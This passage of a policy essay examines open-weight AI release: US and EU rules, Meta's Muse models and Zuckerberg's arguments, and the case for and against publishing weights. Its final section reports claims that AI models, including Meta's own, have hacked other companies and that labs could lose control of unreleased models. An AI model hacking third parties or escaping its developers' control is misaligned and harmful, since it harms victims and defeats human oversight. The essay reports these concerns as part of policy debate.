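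This resembles NTIA's plan for one risk, with an indicator, a threshold and a response. But the response is to help defenders, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The extra 30 days also give the government a head start, effectively lengthening the runway by a month. Even then, a decision that takes nine months would come too late to address hacking.

It is disputed how voluntary the arrangement is. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group vetted by the government. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only.

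The administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so its treatment of open weights is known only through the press. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes a clause stating that nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the framework apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether. Under the clause as Axios describes it, the government could still ask to test an American model before its weights go public, which is the only time a test could lead to keeping them private. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

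Congress may replace the framework. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals as they stood on 4 December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal use or release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and has no binding federal safety standards.

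None of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe is specific to open weights. A power to block releases would presumably cover publishing weights as well as opening a hosted service, provided the model meets the SAFE AI Act's definition of an advanced model. That would give the government the restriction that NTIA had left as a later option. The Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, though it is much less clear how this should work when a stranger has fine-tuned the model first.

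Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than twice AISI's longest estimate of the lag in hacking. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but these would not affect weights people had already downloaded.

### Legal limits in the United States and the EU

NTIA suggested that export-control law might already allow some restrictions but did not examine the question in detail. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and in May the department announced that it would withdraw the rule. A general duty to get permission before publishing weights would need a clearer legal basis. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could impose one only under an existing statute or a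 new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt without either. Some people also argued in comments to NTIA that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers sharing weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read model weights that way, so a court might treat them differently, but a government that banned their publication should expect a First Amendment challenge.

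The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some open-weight models from part of its rules. Their developers need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, so a restrictive licence like Llama's would probably rule a model out. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", as the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also makes clear. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* identifies Article 55 as the source of the duties for these models. Developers must test them, reduce the risks, and track and report serious incidents, whether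 the weights are open or closed. Tracking incidents is harder with open weights because the developer has no records of use to search.

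## What Meta, open-source advocates and safety researchers argue

Meta has made the best-known case for publishing model weights, but since 2024 it has begun keeping its strongest models closed. On 23 July 2024, a week before NTIA's report came out, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* to accompany Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Zuckerberg compared open models to Linux, the free operating system that displaced commercial rivals on most servers. He argued that companies could adapt an open model to their needs, keep their data to themselves and avoid depending on one supplier.

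Zuckerberg acknowledged that releasing models openly served Meta's own interests. Meta didn't sell access to its models, so giving them away cost it little, and an open standard would mean it didn't have to build on a competitor's platform. On safety, he argued that outsiders could examine an open model for faults. He also expected governments and large institutions, which can run the same models on far more computers, to keep individual wrongdoers in check. He doubted that closing American models would keep them from China, since spies could steal weights that fit on a thumb drive.

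But three months earlier, Zuckerberg had said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible.

### From Llama to Muse

A year later, the limit appeared in Meta's official statements. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that AI beyond human ability was in sight and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025) took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

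In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model in a new series, without publishing its weights. It powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could use it through an API. Fortune (2026) judged it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, though Meta hoped to release later versions openly.

On 10 August Zuckerberg published a much longer essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single AI can serve everyone, because people want incompatible things, and that safety comes from many people and institutions keeping each other in check. He says that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer would win cases they ought to lose, but that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He describes the "most dangerous scenario" as leading labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. Axios' *Zuckerberg*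 quotes him as more worried about centralisation than about any of the specific risks other people raise. On the same day Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a permissive licence.

### Muse Wonder stays closed

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would also release the weights, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 October it launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes as built to run personal and professional agents. Meta kept Muse Wonder's weights private, but on 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open.

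The two models differ noticeably in capability. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with the best models from OpenAI and Google. Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had offered version 1.2 to developers as a hosted model since August. If Lambert is right, the open release followed about two months of hosted use, which amounts to a short staged release, whether or not Meta planned it that way.

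In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports from Bloomberg that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave security and performance as the reasons Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology. Meta said it published Muse Spark Open to spread the benefits of AI and to help safety research across the field.

Zuckerberg's August essay suggests a commercial motive as well. He writes that labs copy each other's innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is very valuable. He also plans to sell extra computing power to users by auction. In 2024 Meta could argue that it had no model revenue to protect, but that is no longer true. Security and profit are now both reasons to keep the best model closed, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each mattered.

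The licence for Muse Spark Open protects Meta's business too. According to Lambert, products must display the words "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy the model, and the terms extend to the model's outputs. In his essay, Zuckerberg defends distillation (training one model on another's outputs) on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But Lambert finds it legally unclear whether developers can safely distil Muse Spark Open under Meta's licence.

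### Meta's tests and its board

Meta tested Muse Spark Open under its own rules for severe risks and announced that it met the thresholds for release. The April 2026 version of those rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Staff and outside experts describe specific catastrophes, work out which abilities would help cause them, and test for those abilities, typically on a version of the model without safeguards. Meta then adds safeguards and assesses the remaining risk.

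Muse Spark Open received extra safety training because it has to resist misuse without the filters a host would run. Lambert notes that its model card, a fact sheet published with the weights, still advises businesses to add their own filters.

Meta reported strong safeguards and put detailed results in the model card, but the full evaluation report was only due "soon". The weights were therefore public before outsiders could check all the evidence. This matters less with a hosted model, because the company can still act on what its critics find. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the closed original, so it can't supply the missing evidence. In the October announcement, Meta also doesn't say whether it tried to train the safeguards away, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

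Zuckerberg wrote in August that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He announced that Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model met them. Under the April framework, either the chief AI officer or a subordinate, the director of alignment and risk, approved deployments, while the board had general oversight of compliance. Zuckerberg still controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, so he could in principle replace directors who opposed him.

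### How far the argument reaches

Meta's practice is less hypocritical than it may look. Zuckerberg warns about labs that keep powerful models to themselves, and Meta lets people use Muse Wonder. Most of his essay is about giving billions of people access to AI agents, which a company can do without publishing weights.

But if a hosted service is enough to distribute power, the essay gives little reason to publish weights at all. If it isn't enough, Meta is withholding the model that would matter most. A company that hosts everyone's superintelligent lawyer can change, restrict or withdraw it. Only people with their own copies are safe from that, and Meta offers them a weaker model. In effect, Meta accepts that some models are too capable or too valuable to publish, and disagrees with its critics about which ones.

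Hardware also limits how widely open weights disperse power. Muse Spark Open can run on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each, but most people will use it through a cloud company. Because several competing firms host the model, this still disperses power, but much less than if everyone had a copy.

### The advocates who don't need Meta

Many people favour open weights without trusting Meta. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future called Zuckerberg "annoyingly out of touch" but agreed with him that open-source AI is important (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Lane objected that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, however open they were, and he wants as much competition as possible.

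The most careful version of the advocates' case is *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024). The 25 authors include academics, civil-society researchers and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face. They argue that open weights let more people decide what a model may do, speed up science, make models easier to inspect and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. They also concede that a developer cannot monitor or recall copies of a released model.

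Kapoor and colleagues argue that a convincing claim of danger should name the threat, describe how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, show how much risk open models add, and consider how easily society could adapt. They found that research on misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons, had mostly not done this. In their worked examples, open models added little risk in finding software flaws, but considerable risk in producing sexual images of people without their consent. Several of the researchers urged NTIA to take this approach when it asked for comments, and NTIA's test of marginal risk closely resembles it.

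In October 2023 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. Its signatories, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, acknowledged that people can abuse open models but argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group in Washington, sees openness as a way to strengthen competition and hold AI companies to account.

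Open weights let researchers study a model's inner workings without the company's permission, and the company cannot cut off a critic's access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), suggests giving selected researchers deeper access to closed models instead. This would provide much of the scientific benefit, but the company would probably choose the researchers.

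Open-weight models differ from open-source software in whether all users have a reason to install fixes. People who run Linux want a fix when volunteers find a security hole, because the hole exposes them to attack. If researchers find that a model will help someone make a weapon, the fix restricts what the user can do with the model, so users who want that help have no reason to install it, even though honest users will.

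Meta's privacy plans complicate the usual division between open and closed models. Zuckerberg promises a mode for hosted agents in which even Meta cannot see what a user does. A hospital could get much of the privacy of a private copy without downloading anything. Meta could still repair or withdraw the model, but it would give up its ability to watch for misuse, much as it does when it publishes weights.

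Advocates also prefer controls on harmful uses to controls on weights. Laws against fraud or child sexual abuse apply whatever software the offender used, and Meta argues that governments can regulate dangerous materials more easily than the spread of knowledge. The argument is persuasive for biological weapons, because an attacker has to obtain physical supplies. It is much weaker for hacking, which needs no rare materials, and for images that stay on a private disk, since the law can't be enforced until someone detects the harmful use.

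### A decision that can't be reversed

The researchers who worry most about open weights also recognize these benefits. In their paper, Casper and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, value what open models offer to research and competition and treat the risks as a set of technical problems to solve. Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman co-wrote both that paper and the one by Kapoor and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence a developer should have before releasing a particular model.

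Safety researchers want stronger proof that a model is safe before an open release than before a hosted one, because a developer cannot take back published weights. While the model's dangers are unknown, the developer can host it and decide later whether to publish. Seger and colleagues go further, arguing that the risks of publishing some highly capable models may outweigh the benefits, and Toh and Jain would keep the most capable models closed.

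Zuckerberg writes that history offers little guide to how likely AI-assisted biological attacks are, and that attackers have long been able to make harmful compounds but have rarely done so. If harmful examples begin to emerge, he adds, "we should adjust our strategy". That plan is reasonable for a hosted model, but if the harm emerges after a model's weights are published, the adjustment can affect only later models.

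Advocates can answer that waiting also does damage that is hard to undo. Businesses that adopt a closed service or a foreign model in the meantime may not switch later, and researchers lose time with the model. Some evidence about a model's effects appears only after people use it freely, so requiring proof before release could become a permanent ban. Staged release partly answers this objection because its trial period has a fixed end, but it doesn't settle what the developer should do if the trial is inconclusive.

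### Many attackers, many defenders

Zuckerberg argues that misuse can be countered because defenders will have the same models as attackers and more computers to run them on. He expects widely available AI to find and repair software flaws faster than criminals can exploit them. He cites Hugging Face as evidence, saying it used open models to patch vulnerabilities during a recent security incident.

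The example supports the modest claim that open models are useful to defenders in an emergency. Whether defenders gain more than attackers is a separate question, and in hacking the answer depends on routine practices such as installing updates. The attacks that the NCSC described in November exploited familiar weaknesses, against which good practice was already a sufficient defence. A model that writes better updates won't protect organisations that don't install them. Zuckerberg may still be right over several years, especially if AI can write software that is provably free of whole classes of flaws, but attackers can use the models in the meantime.

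The comparison with lawyers often fails outside hacking. Two equally skilled lawyers can argue against each other in court, but a person whose photograph someone has turned into a sexual image gains nothing from having the same image model. In biology, a defender needs time to develop, test, make and distribute a vaccine, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg himself wants regulators to approve new medicines faster for this reason. So the balance between attack and defense has to be judged for each threat, as Kapoor and colleagues proposed, and not assumed from the number of defenders.

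### If China publishes anyway

Lambert estimates that more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would be better than the best Western one if not for Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection. Even Muse Spark Open ranks behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which Chinese companies released in the summer of 2026. An attacker who wants the most capable model can use one of those instead, so on this evidence, withholding Muse Spark Open's weights would have denied attackers little.

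Meta argues more broadly that any policy delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. Zuckerberg opposes restricting foreign open models and would rather make American ones more competitive, partly by relaxing limits on training data and distillation. Wang expects Chinese developers to build on Muse Spark Open and welcomes the prospect.

The argument that Chinese releases make American restraint pointless holds only for models no better than those China has already published. If Meta released the weights of Muse Wonder, it would make a stronger model available to everyone, so American restraint matters a great deal in that case. This reasoning is more consistent with what Meta did in October than with what Zuckerberg wrote in August.

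Lambert finds that businesses and developers adopt Western open models far more than Chinese models of the same size and performance. An American release can therefore bring a capability to many new users even if Chinese models already offer it. Most of these users will be harmless, but a few who would never have tried a Chinese model may misuse the American one.

Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 also shows that Chinese companies do not always publish immediately. Z.AI is one company, and its caution may not last, but the release suggests that American restraint need not be unilateral.

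### Small steps that add up

Meta can defend Muse Spark Open by pointing to stronger Chinese models, and the next Chinese developer can point to Meta's. OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this weakness of marginal risk. If ten releases each raise an attacker's chance of success by two percentage points, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they have raised the chance by 20 points.

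Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reasonably reply that counting every harm that involves an open model can be worse, because analysts may then restrict useful models for no gain in safety.

One remedy is to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its latest rivals. Regulators could measure how much more help a model gives than the tools available in, say, 2023, and agree in advance how much is too much. Meta's April framework does something similar by defining risk according to how substantially a model would contribute to a specified catastrophe. A fixed limit would show when the small steps had added up to too much, but it would not determine who should stop first, and a company that stopped alone would achieve little while others continued.

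### The models nobody outside can test

Some people think the debate over published weights distracts from a more urgent danger, the models that companies have built but not released. Zuckerberg's version of this view is that nothing would check a lab with a private superintelligence. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, raises a similar concern from a safety perspective. It argues that a company could use its best models to speed up its own AI research, and could gain enormous power or lose control of a model before outsiders knew the model existed.

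Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejects Meta's solution. Chan and Ortutay report that Aguirre replied to Zuckerberg's essay by citing at least three recent incidents in which AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies, and doubted that anyone could control something far more intelligent. Aguirre wants governments to pause the development of advanced AI. If a developer can't control its own model, giving everyone a copy would not obviously make it safer.

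Open weights also reveal little about secret models as long as companies publish only their second-best ones. Outsiders can examine Muse Spark Open, but learning about a stronger unreleased model requires access inside the company. Zuckerberg proposes that labs give the government intermediate versions of new models during training and provide engineers to help it repair vulnerable systems. The SAFE AI Act would rely on its government evaluators instead. Either measure could give the government some knowledge of the most powerful models while the weights stay private.
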